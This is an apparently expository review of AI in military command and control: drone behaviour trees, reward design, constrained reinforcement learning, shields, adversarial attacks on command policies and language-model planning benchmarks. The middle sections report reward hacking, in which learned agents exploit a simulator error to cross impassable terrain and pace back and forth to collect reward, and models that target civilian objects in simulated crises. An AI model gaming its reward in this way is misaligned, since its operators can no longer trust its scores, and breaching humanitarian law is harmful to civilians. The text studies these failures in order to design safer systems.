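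Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, used 1,053 examples from this work to test whether a language model could work out from a player's description where the troops went. Their method turns the description into a series of pairs. Each pair has an intent in plain words, such as "reinforce a border to deter the enemy", and a constraint that a program can check, such as "place 5 troops on territory A". If A(s) is the set of actions possible in situation s, the constraint κ reduces it to

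A_κ(s) = {a ∈ A(s) : κ(a) = 1}

where κ(a) is 1 if action a satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A search program then builds a plan from the actions that remain. It favours those that have scored well so far, those it has rarely tried, and those the language model considers likely.

The researchers scored each plan by how much of it one would have to move, and how far, to match the player's own placement, so a lower score was better.

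| Model | Plain request | Constraints only | Search only | Constraints and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On its own, writing out the constraints did not improve any model's results over a plain request, and searching without constraints made every model's results worse. Doing both reduced the distance by 3 to 22 per cent. The benefit over simpler methods can be small: asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step gave a distance of 0.54, close to its best of 0.51.

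Alrashedy and colleagues also corrupted up to 30 per cent of the constraints in 100 examples, and the plans got gradually worse without collapsing. But the errors they introduced were all wrong troop numbers. Naming the wrong territory or leaving out a constraint could do more damage. Among the method's main failures, they list misread constraints, incomplete constraints, and constraints so strict that they rule out good moves.

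Like Shattuck's scoring of company commanders, the distance measure treats one answer as correct even though several might serve the intent. The model also only has to reconstruct a decision the player has already made, and does not have to respond to anything unexpected.

In a separate study, 18 people stated an intent and watched the system play full turns of Risk. It sometimes followed their strategy, sometimes just tried to win, and sometimes worked against them. They rated it higher for alignment, transparency, usability and trust when it followed their strategy. This is encouraging but unsurprising. No version followed the strategy without using the pairs, so the study can't show that the pairs caused the higher ratings.

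### Tasks that nobody wrote down

Designers also disagree about whether software should add what the commander left out. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a language model to extract the higher commander's intent and the stated tasks from a written order. The model would then infer further tasks that the mission requires, as human staffs do when they analyse a mission. For example, a unit told to seize an objective may first have to secure a road to it.

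*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for commanding spacecraft that manoeuvre around other spacecraft, follows the opposite rule. It instructs the model to extract only stated intent, preserve the number and order of the stated phases, and leave blank any field the command doesn't support. If the result fails a check, the system sends the model an error message, the original command and the model's previous answer.

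At the bridge, the software could usefully add a rotation so that the drones don't all need charging at once, but it could also do harm by adding a task to follow a retreating column across the border. Leaving fields blank avoids that harm, but then someone has to think of the rotation. A reasonable compromise is to let the software suggest extra tasks and mark them as suggestions, so that the commander can see which parts of the plan they didn't order.

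### Giving the objective directly to a learned policy

It is also possible to skip the intermediate form and train a policy to respond to the words themselves. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, did this for a simulated ground battle. Their agent commands up to ten companies. On each turn it receives a map, information about both sides' forces, and the operator's objective in words. An ordinary policy chooses an action a from an observation o alone, but this one also depends on the objective g:

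π(a | o, g)

The agent issues its orders in a vocabulary of 22 symbols, including ten digits and the verbs "attack", "move" and "observe". A larger vocabulary had made training very slow. Scripted routines then carry out the orders.

Each objective has its own reward. The objective stays fixed early in training, and later the program picks objectives at random and changes the reward to match. The agent so learns to associate each phrase with the behaviour that scored well under it. An operator can change the objective during a mission, for instance from moving unseen to destroying the enemy.

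Möbius and colleagues gave one trained policy two objectives in the same scenario. It moved its companies differently when the objective was to attack as quickly as possible than when it was to keep its own losses low. Keeping losses low was usually the better strategy. They also found that training on three priorities instead of one took longer at first but eventually produced a higher win rate, probably because the agent had explored more tactics. They did not measure how often the agent did what its objective required. One could measure this by running the same battles many times under each objective and comparing the losses and the time taken.

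Even when an objective is given in words, the policy has learned only the phrases that appeared in training, and only in the sense that the reward gave them. If the reward for low losses counts tanks and ignores crews, the agent learns that "losses" means tanks lost. A commander who types something new, such as "hold them until dark", can't assume that the policy will respond sensibly. In the bridge example, the designer would have to train the drones for both purposes, calling up the reserve and blowing up the bridge, before the commander could switch between them.

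### What reading the result back can catch

A back brief works well when the mistake is visible and the commander knows the right answer. A commander who reads the screen carefully will notice if it shows 13 minutes instead of 30, sector B instead of sector A, or "abort" instead of "suspend". A back brief can also catch, for example, behaviour trees that are valid but wrong, which the parser accepts but a person might not.

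Missing information is harder to spot because commanders already know why they want the bridge watched. They may read "watch A and B, give 30 minutes' warning" and fill in the purpose from memory without noticing that the machine doesn't have it. Ambiguous words are also hard to spot. If the screen shows "report any enemy approach", the commander will agree, even if the software counts only vehicles. In Shattuck and Woods's experiment, the company commanders briefed their orders back, and some still disagreed with their battalion commander about what "delay" meant.

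A display can also be correct when the instructions behind it are wrong. If a language model summarises the commander's text for the screen and separately writes the constraints for the drones, the commander checks only the summary, not the constraints the drones follow. The software should therefore generate the back brief from the instructions the drones will execute. This is difficult with a policy like Möbius's, because the only readable part is the objective the operator typed in.

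Frequent checks also have drawbacks. In noise, an operator using the voice system would have to correct more than one command in three, which could take longer than flying the drones by hand. If the system were right 98 times in 100, the operator would probably get used to pressing "yes" and might miss the two errors.

The commander can catch some of the hidden errors if the back brief shows the drones' decisions as well as the order. Before the mission, the software could simulate the translated order in a few situations and list what the drones would do. The commander may not notice that the definition of "enemy approach" omits boats, but they will probably object to a line that reads "six boats on the river, heading for the bridge: no report".

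## How do doctrine rules and learned policies perform on their own?

After an order has been translated, each drone still has to choose an action every second or so. For these choices, a script is usually easier to predict and repair than a learned policy, but in at least one simulated battle a learned policy beat a script based on doctrine by a wide margin.

### A script for the bridge

The software in a drone runs through its behaviour tree many times a minute, starting from the top each time and acting on the first branch whose condition is true. An urgent branch can therefore interrupt a less urgent one. Each of the four drones at the bridge might carry this tree:

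| Branch | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The next move would enter zone Red | Turn back from the border |
| 2 | The battery is below 20 per cent | Tell the other drones and fly home |
| 3 | A vehicle is moving towards the bridge | Report it, then follow it |
| 4 | The other drone over this sector has left its search pattern | Search the whole sector alone |
| 5 | None (always applies) | Fly the next leg of the search pattern |

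Drones 1 and 2 start over sector A at 0600. For 40 minutes the first four conditions are false, so both drones fly their search patterns. At 0640 drone 1's camera detects a truck 18 kilometres from the bridge, driving towards it at 30 kilometres an hour. Branches 1 and 2 don't apply, so the software runs branch 3 and the battalion gets 36 minutes' warning. Drone 1 follows the truck, while drone 2 switches to branch 4 and widens its search to cover the whole sector. At 0650 drone 1's battery falls below 20 per cent, branch 2 takes over, and the drone flies home. The truck is still 13 kilometres from the bridge, and drone 2 may not have it in view.

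Suppose an enemy company has parked under trees 12 kilometres from the bridge to wait for dark. Drone 1 flies over and its camera recognises ten military vehicles. None is moving, so the condition for branch 3 is false and the drone continues its pattern. When the company sets off, it needs 24 minutes to reach the bridge, which is less than the reserve company needs. A human scout would have reported the parked vehicles, but whoever wrote the tree did not consider an enemy that stops on the way.

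Two of the rules can also conflict. Suppose the truck takes a road that cuts through a corner of zone Red. Drone 1 follows it under branch 3 as far as the border, where branch 1 turns the drone back. Once the drone is clear of the border, branch 3 sends it forward again because the truck is still in view. The drone shuttles back and forth until its battery runs low, neither following the truck nor searching the sector. Branch 1 takes priority at the border, so the drone never enters the zone, but there is no rule for going round and waiting where the road comes out, as a sensible operator would.

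An officer and an engineer can deal with both faults fairly quickly. Four true-or-false conditions give only 16 combinations, so the officer and engineer can check each one and agree what the drone should do. That review would miss the shuttling, which appears only over several steps, but a short simulation would reveal it. To catch parked vehicles, the engineer could change branch 3 to "a military vehicle is within 20 kilometres of the bridge" and load the new version before the next flight, leaving the other four branches unchanged.

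But the repair also makes the drones report every burnt-out tank each time they pass it. An exception for vehicles already reported would stop that, although it would fail if a working tank parked beside a wreck. Each exception is reasonable, but the number of pairs of rules that might conflict grows quickly, from 10 with 5 rules to 1,225 with 50. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) say in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* that the rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain in this way, because every new weapon or tactic required more rules, and the rules often interacted unpredictably.

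### When guidance becomes a condition

Suppose a force's doctrine advises scouts to keep an enemy in sight once they have found it. An officer would still let a lone truck go if following it meant leaving open a road that tanks might use. Branch 3 includes the advice but not this exception, so an enemy who notices can draw the drones away by sending a few trucks in different directions.

The programmer should add "unless this leaves the sector empty", but doctrine doesn't list every exception, because its writers expect officers to recognise them. U.S. Army doctrine distinguishes the "art of command", which includes judgement and experience, from the "science of control", which covers systems and procedures. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) use this distinction in *AI Command and Staff* to argue that machines can help with control but cannot take over command. Whether or not they are right, a reporting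 format or a fuel reserve loses little when coded, while advice about when to break contact loses the judgement that made it useful.

### Fuzzy rules in air defence

Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, built a simulated air-defence command post that used fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. An aircraft might count as 0.7 "close" and 0.9 "fast". The system multiplies the two, so a rule that requires both applies with a strength of 0.63. It then rates the threat by averaging the conclusions of all the rules, weighted by strength.

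The rules used six inputs. Range, speed, altitude, angle of attack and type of target had three levels each, and the enemy's probable intent had five, which makes 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 possible rules. Das wrote only a minimal set and let the software interpolate the rest. This saved much work, but no expert had approved the answer for most combinations. The ratings Das describes look sensible. For example, a cargo aircraft that was close to the runway and meant to attack it ranked above a much more dangerous aircraft far away.

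When several plans applied at once, the command post chose the one with the highest threat rating, so it did not depend on a fixed order of branches. A separate agent for the surveillance radar had four plans, including reporting to the command post and changing frequency to escape jamming. In 500 simulated runs, Das found no case where this agent pursued two incompatible plans at once, but the check does not show that it chose the right plan. His statistical tests add little. In one, he accepts a fitted distribution because the test statistic exceeds the critical value, although by his own definition he should reject it.

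The system defended the runway without human help and worked well with up to 30 weapons against 90 targets. Beyond that its performance fell, partly because planning got harder and partly because it had no more weapons to allocate. Das left the rules of engagement, including visual identification of targets, for future work, although they are among the easiest things to write as rules and a real air-defence commander would want them first.

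### The Army's artificial commander

Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory hoped that learning would spare them from endlessly writing rules. Goecks and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an "artificial commander" in two simulators. They used a scenario called Tiger Claw, in which an armoured force, Blue, has to cross a dry riverbed and defeat the defenders, Red. The scenario came from military experts at the Army's course for captains at Fort Benning, according to *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021).

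One simulator was the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers redrew its map to resemble the real terrain and turned its science-fiction units into rough equivalents of tanks, infantry and artillery. The other was OpSim, a military planning tool with its own scripted commander, a set of rules that military experts had written from doctrine.

| | StarCraft II | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
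| Practice battles | 8,000 | 212,000 |
| Reward for destroying an enemy unit | +10 | +1 |
| Reward for losing a unit | −10 | −1 |
| Reward for movement | +10 for crossing the riverbed, −10 for retreating | −0.01 per kilometre from the goal, at every step |
| Opponent in the comparison | One human player over 10 battles | The scripted commander |
| Result over 100 test battles | Slightly higher score, fewer Blue losses | Blue losses of 0.4 instead of about 4, Red losses of 8.4 instead of 5.4 |

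In the paper's introduction and conclusions, the researchers say that the trained agents can significantly outperform both the human and the doctrine-based commander. The results support this only for the doctrine-based commander. The researchers describe the agent as comparable to the human player and slightly better, and ten battles by one person are a weak basis for comparison.

The OpSim result is much stronger. The scripted commander destroyed between one and two Red units for each unit it lost, while the learned commander destroyed about 21 by fighting only with its tank and armoured infantry companies and keeping its more vulnerable units out of reach. An officer would recognise this as a reasonable tactic, and the policy learned it without instruction. But the learned commander had trained on this one battle 212,000 times, while the scripted commander was a general tool supplied with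 the simulator. The comparison also covered only losses, so it isn't clear which commander was better at reaching the objective.

The rewards contain military judgements that no commander seems to have made. In both simulators, losing one unit to destroy one enemy unit breaks even. In OpSim, being 10 kilometres from the goal reduces the reward by 0.1 at each step, so arriving ten steps sooner is worth as much as destroying one enemy unit. Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that their policies would sacrifice units for a higher final score, and that the penalty for losses is hard to balance against the other goals. They also describe an earlier experiment by Boron and Darken, in which changing only the discount factor made simulated units follow different principles of war.

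In early training runs, the agent exploited a simulator error that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. The researchers say that such exploits often go unnoticed until somebody examines the finished policy.

### A reward that leaves sector B empty

A reward can also be wrong in a perfectly accurate simulator. Suppose the designer of the bridge watch wants as much observation as possible and gives one point for each minute that a drone spends watching a sector. Sector A is next to the launch site. Sector B is so far away that drones assigned to it spend half their time flying to the sector and returning to recharge.

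| Plan | Points a minute from A | Points a minute from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four drones over A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Two drones over each sector | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Over a two-hour watch, sending all four drones to sector A earns 480 points, while covering both sectors earns 360. A properly trained policy will therefore send all four to sector A and leave sector B unwatched. The engineers will see the score climb towards 480 and have no reason to suspect a problem until they check where the drones went. A script with the same fault would contain a line sending every drone to sector A, and any officer who read it would object.

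The designer mistakenly valued a second, third and fourth camera over the same sector as highly as the first. A better reward would give one point a minute for each sector that has at least one camera over it. Crowding into sector A would then earn 1 point a minute, and covering both sectors would earn 2, if the drones assigned to sector B took turns. This reward still doesn't reward the drones for reporting what they see, so it needs other terms. After each change, the engineers have to retrain the policy and check all of its behaviour, since retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault.

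### Six hours on a desktop computer

Five years after the Tiger Claw experiments, *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) tested whether a small unit could train a policy for its own mission in the few hours it has for planning. Corbett, at the U.S. Army Cyber Institute, used a desktop computer costing about $4,000 to $5,000, whereas the OpSim policy had needed 44 hours on a high-performance computing system. The task was simpler in that it involved a squad of about ten soldiers trying to destroy an enemy squad in a simulated village. But the training area was the size of Rhode Island, and the policy received only its own position and that of its objective.

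Training finished in under four hours, within the six-hour limit. The squad's score rose and then levelled off, so it had learned something, but it never destroyed the enemy. Corbett then tried four variations, each changing one part of the training.

| Version | Average reward | Enemy kills per run | Own losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
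| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards for individual casualties | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The highest-scoring version killed nobody. Only one version killed anyone, and its score was among the lowest, though not strictly comparable because it left out some of the rewards. Corbett's explanation, that training settled too early on a mediocre solution, is plausible, but the reward values may also have contributed. The squad got +5 for destroying the enemy unit, +0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, and +0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. Over a run of 5,000 decisions, it could earn up to 10 points just by approaching the enemy, while destroying an enemy unit of ten soldiers earned 9.5.

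In the version without the exploration bonus, nobody died, so the squad could gain positive reward only by moving closer to the enemy. The average reward of 8.20 is equivalent to about 4,100 rewarded steps towards an enemy the squad never fought. The penalty for moving away was only 0.0008, so the squad could gain reward by walking back and forth. As with the drones crowding into sector A, a small reward that the designer added to encourage useful behaviour came to rival the reward for the mission itself.

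Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough to produce plans for tactical leaders in real time. He proposes to start training from the leader's own plan, but has not yet tested the idea.

### Corrupted observations and unfamiliar enemies

The policies in these experiments received accurate information about the simulated battlefield. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained command policies in StarCraft II, on the Tiger Claw map and on a map where Blue defends. They then slightly altered the information the policies received.

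In most cases, even small changes to a policy's input cut its reward steeply. Units headed for areas with no enemy or moved back and forth around one spot. On the defensive map, a policy that had learned to aggressively pursue the enemy retreated instead. Partly trained policies were less affected because the changes rarely altered their choices. But they performed worse even with unchanged input, so stopping training early is not much of a solution.

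The test was severe because the researchers designed the changes to do as much harm as possible and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the policy. Accidental interference, such as rain on a camera lens, wouldn't target the policy's weaknesses so precisely. Still, a real enemy will try to deceive the drones, and engineers can't read through a neural network as they can a script to see which false readings would be dangerous. A false image can fool the script at the bridge too, but engineers can work out in advance what the drone will do if it "sees" a truck that isn't there.

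Learned agents can also be brittle against opponents unlike those in their training, even if they play real-time strategy games very well, as Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*. Dabholkar's policies, for example, faced only a Red force that followed a fixed policy.

Scripts don't depend on a training opponent, but they are easier for a real opponent to study. An enemy who watches the drones fly the same search pattern for a week will know when each road is clear.

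### Language models as staff officers

A language model can read doctrine as text, so nobody has to turn each principle into a condition or a reward. The Army team behind the artificial commander used this approach in *COA-GPT* (2024). According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), the system gives a language model military doctrine and the details of a mission, and the model returns courses of action within seconds.

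Such a system needs to understand the doctrine it reads. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open-ended questions drawn from public U.S. doctrine and defence news. GPT-5, by now an older model, got 92 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right and scored 72 out of 100 on the open-ended ones. Open models small enough for a unit to run on its own computer got 63 to 78 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, and further training on defence material raised one of them to 86 per cent. GPT-5's score may be inflated, because the researchers had also used it to discard questions whose answers it judged invalid.

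The specially trained model did less well, at 81 per cent, on questions about the conditions, limits and exceptions that apply to doctrine. A script tends to leave these out, and an officer most needs them when a plan no longer fits the situation. Park and colleagues also gave a small model relevant passages with each question, without training it further. Its multiple-choice score rose only from 77 to 81 per cent, and answers took about ten times as long. But a unit can replace the passages in minutes when doctrine changes, whereas a specially trained model keeps its old knowledge until someone retrains it.

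Applying doctrine to a mission takes more than knowing it. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the work a planning staff does at the start of an operation. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief setting out the tasks, limits, risks and decisions ahead. Planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements across ten such crises, and another language model checked the briefs against them. On a sample of verdicts, this checker agreed with the majority of four human planners 78 per cent of the time.

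The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 per cent when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a judgement that none of the documents stated. Models did well on limits (72 per cent) and badly on the information the commander would need for later decisions (31 per cent). At least six in ten failures were omissions. In one brief, a model replaced the seven governments named in the documents with "willing regional partners", which is too vague to plan from.

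Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, since a planning team would need a week or more to write each one. Officers miss things too, as the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's experiment did. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter also cut off nine of the model's briefs mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the crises. A staff would need to know before an operation whether a filter will stop its software from working on it.

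AI planning tools have done much better on narrower tasks. In DASH-2, a 2025 U.S. Air Force experiment, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the AI tools produced ten plans in about 8 seconds, though not all of them would have worked, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The Air Force Reserve Command says the software was as accurate as humans, and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

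In the next experiment, DASH-3, Nellis Air Force Base reports that 97 per cent of the best systems' plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those by humans, who took about 19 minutes. Comparing the best systems with typical human performance favours the machines, but the gap is large. Strike planning also suits software because it can calculate fuel, flying time and weapons, whereas much of the work in MA-Bench is noticing what the documents don't mention.

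People don't always catch a poor plan. In a wargame at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025, a team asked a system based on GPT-4o for a plan early in the game. Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe the game, say the plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but better models could make people even less likely to check plans because the plans would be right more often.

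Language models can also break rules they can state. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, which violates international humanitarian law, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the fourfold difference between models of the same period means that legal risk depends on which model is chosen. A script that compares targets with a list of protected sites would check every target, but it would protect only the sites on the list.

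## How can doctrine guide or limit a learned policy?

Designers can bring doctrine into a learned policy in five ways. They can start training from doctrinal behaviour, add doctrinal terms to the reward, limit how often the policy breaks a rule, use a shield to block or replace forbidden actions while the policy is running, or turn the finished policy into rules that an officer can read. Some of these methods only influence what the policy learns, while a shield can overrule it. The choice matters because officers apply doctrine with judgement but have to obey rules of engagement.

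### Starting from doctrinal behaviour

Early in training, while the four drones still fly at random, they would hardly ever report a column in time, so they would get almost no positive rewards to learn from. Corbett's squad may have had a similar problem, which he proposed to fix by starting training from the leader's own plan.

Imitation is one way to do that. The designer records demonstrations, perhaps 500 simulated watches flown by experienced operators or by the script, and adjusts the network so that the demonstrated actions become more probable. In symbols, training minimises

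L = −Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where oᵢ is what the drone observed at moment i and aᵢ is what the demonstrator did. Reinforcement learning then takes over, starting from a policy that already flies search patterns and reports vehicles. Doctrine can also supply only the starting positions, such as two drones over each sector, and leave every later move to learning.

Imitation learning needs someone to produce demonstrations, and a policy trained only on them is fragile. A small error can take a drone somewhere no demonstrator went, and the demonstrations include no example of how to get back. A drone with a 1 per cent chance of such an error each minute would make at least one in 70 per cent of two-hour watches. Reinforcement learning helps because it gives the drone practice in recovering.

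However, the policy may not keep following doctrine during reinforcement learning, because training favours demonstrated behaviour only while it earns enough reward. This is useful when the doctrine is wrong. Drones that imitated the script would ignore parked vehicles at first, but they could learn to report them if the simulated enemy sometimes parked and a drone happened to report a parked vehicle. If the demonstrations led the policy to give the demonstrated actions very high probability, though, it would rarely try others, and bad behaviour could persist through a long training run.

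### Rewards that advise without binding

A designer can also reward drones for getting into situations that doctrine recommends. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each situation s a number, its potential Φ(s), that rates how promising it is. At the bridge, Φ might be 4 when drones are watching both sectors, 2 when they are watching one, and 0 when they are watching neither. Whenever the situation changes from s to s′, the training program adds this to the ordinary reward:

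F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 0.99, a drone that reaches sector B while another is watching sector A earns 0.99 × 4 − 2 = 1.96 points immediately, before any enemy appears. If it leaves sector B empty again, it loses 2.02 points.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting them as usual:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel, however many steps there are. If the potential is 0 when the mission ends, only −Φ₀ remains. Every policy starts from the same situation, so all their totals change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about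 the task.

The potential Φ must be zero when the mission ends. If it were still 4 because both sectors were covered, a policy could collect extra points by having the drones in the right place at the last minute. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement for missions of finite length.

Shaping also prevents the squad from raising its total reward by walking back and forth, as it could under Corbett's rewards. Suppose a drone enters sector B and leaves on the next step. It gains 1.96 and then loses 2.02, which discounting reduces to 2.00, so its total is −0.04. It would have had the same total if it had stayed away for those two steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop can still earn points, but no policy can raise its total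 by looping.

For the same reason, a potential can't forbid anything. Suppose the designer sets Φ at −1,000 inside zone Red and 0 outside. A drone loses 990 points when it enters and gains 1,000 when it leaves one step later. Discounted by that step, the gain is worth 990, so the drone receives no net penalty for crossing the zone.

A wrong potential does not change which policy is best, but training may not find that policy. If the potential rated four drones over sector A highest, the learner would keep sending them there and would rarely discover the benefit of covering sector B. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. A unit with six hours to train could end up with a worse policy than it would have without shaping.

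Shaping can act like a demonstration by giving the learner a starting point. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers learners that estimate how good each action is in each situation. It proves that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potentials added to its estimates. The proof assumes the estimates are stored in a table, so the result may not hold exactly for neural networks.

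### What a penalty permits

An ordinary penalty can change the best policy, but that policy will still break the rule whenever the average gain from doing so exceeds the penalty. At the bridge, a timely report is worth 20 points more than a late one. Suppose a one-minute shortcut through zone Red raises the chance of a timely report by 40 percentage points, for an average gain of 8 points. With a penalty of 5, the shortcut still gains 3 points, so the best policy takes it. With a penalty of 10, it would lose 2 points, so the policy stays out of the zone. But if a faster enemy makes the shortcut worth 60 percentage points, the average gain rises to 12 and the best policy enters the zone again, even though the penalty is still 10.

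A penalty above 20 would deter any shortcut that helps with only one report, but a crossing that gave timely warning of two columns could gain 40.

Bonuses have similar side effects. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour scores best, and that a bonus at every step can reward the policy for dragging a task out. For example, giving a drone a point for each minute it keeps an enemy in sight would encourage it to follow a harmless enemy truck for as long as possible.

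Giving points for compliance suits doctrine better than it suits rules of engagement. Suppose the designer gives 3 points for keeping an enemy in sight, but following an enemy truck would leave a road unwatched, which loses 8 points on average. The policy will let the truck go, as a sensible officer would, without anyone having listed the exception. Mistaken advice also does limited harm, because the policy ignores it when following it would lose more points than it earns. Choosing the point values is difficult because doctrine doesn't specify any.

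### Limiting the average number of breaches

In constrained optimisation, the designer states how many breaches are acceptable and lets the training program find the price. The problem is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is a mission's total reward, C is its total cost, d is the limit, and E means the average over many missions. The program counts the cost separately from the reward. If C is 1 for a mission in which any drone enters zone Red and 0 otherwise, then d = 0.05 allows entry in 5 per cent of missions on average. At one mission a day, this comes to about 18 entries a year.

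The usual way to solve the problem is the multiplier method. The program trains the policy to maximise

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

where the multiplier λ (lambda) acts as the penalty for a breach. From time to time it also adjusts the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

Here η (eta) sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty rises when breaches exceed the limit and falls when they are below it.

Suppose the shortcut through zone Red gains 8 points in 10 per cent of missions, 12 or more in another 5 per cent, and nothing in the rest. Let λ start at 5 and η be 20. At first the best policy takes the shortcut in 15 per cent of missions, which is 0.10 over the limit, so λ rises by 2 to 7. Every shortcut the policy takes still gains more than 7, so the policy doesn't change and λ rises to 9. Now only the shortcuts that gain at least 12 are worth taking, so entries fall to 5 per cent, which is the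 limit, and λ stops changing. In practice the policy needs time to adapt after each adjustment, and λ often overshoots and swings back.

The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but the method offers little protection against individual breaches. In *PROSH* (2025), Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli say that multiplier methods can balance reward against safety violations well, given enough training and tuning, but can't guarantee safety at any point. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, add that a limit on the average doesn't rule out an unsafe event. The penalty also depends on the missions in the simulator. If a real enemy made the shortcut worth 12 points in 15 per cent of missions, the drones would cross the border in those missions, three times as often as the limit allows.

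Sometimes the best policy under an average limit is absurd. Hamel-De le Court et al. give an example with a limit of 0.5, in which the best policy chooses between two actions at random with equal probability. At the bridge, the equivalent would be tossing a weighted coin to decide whether to cross an international border, which a political authority would probably not approve. An average limit makes good sense for false alarms, however, because the commander may be willing to wake the reserve company unnecessarily once a night.

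A limit can also be too strict. If it is close to zero, gusts may make it impossible to meet anywhere near the border. The multiplier then keeps rising until it drives the drones away from the edge of the sector, as any very large penalty would. Training also limits whatever the cost counts, even if that is the wrong thing, for example because the map misplaces the border.

### Blocking actions with a shield

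A shield checks each action before the drone carries it out. This is a form of *regimentation*, which blocks a forbidden action beforehand, whereas *sanctioning* penalises it afterwards. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) recall this distinction from older research on software agents.

The script's first rule can act too late to work as a shield, because it turns a drone back only when its next move would enter zone Red. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second, chooses an action once a second, and can slow down by 4 metres a second every second. It needs 50 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the border, its next move takes it to 10 metres away, so the rule allows the move even though the drone can no longer stop before the border.

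A shield therefore needs a model of where each action could lead. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect whether the drone breaks the rule, so for zone Red it needs the drone's position, its speed and the wind, but not the enemy. Software first marks every state inside the zone as unsafe. It then marks each state from which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. During the mission, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. If the drone starts in an unmarked state and the model is correct, it always has at least one permitted action and never enters the zone.

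This guarantee covers everything the model treats as possible, including the worst gust. If a gust could carry a drone 300 metres, the drone has to stay more than 300 metres from the border, even on calm days when such a gust is very unlikely.

#### Allowing a small risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer accept a small probability p of ever reaching an unsafe state. Their method calculates β(s), the lowest probability of entering the zone that any policy could achieve from state s. It is 1 inside the zone, and elsewhere

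β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The usual way of calculating β starts too low and works upwards, so stopping early would understate the risk. The researchers use methods that approach the answer from above.

The shield gives the drone a risk budget that starts at p. Suppose p is 0.05 and the drone wants to fly along the border, with a 3 per cent chance that the wind carries it over. If x is the budget left after a safe flight, the shield requires

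0.03 × 1 + 0.97x ≤ 0.05

so x can be at most about 0.021. The drone can't then repeat the flight with certainty, but it could decide at random and go about two times in three. The guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards, and the best policy under the shield is also close to the best of all policies that meet the limit. The cost is that the designer must know the relevant probabilities in advance.

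The budget also covers both accidental and deliberate entries. Even with no wind, the drone could use the whole 5 per cent to cross the border deliberately. A force that wanted to allow only entries caused by gusts would have to block every command that would send the drone into the zone and apply the budget only to those gusts.

#### When nobody knows the probabilities

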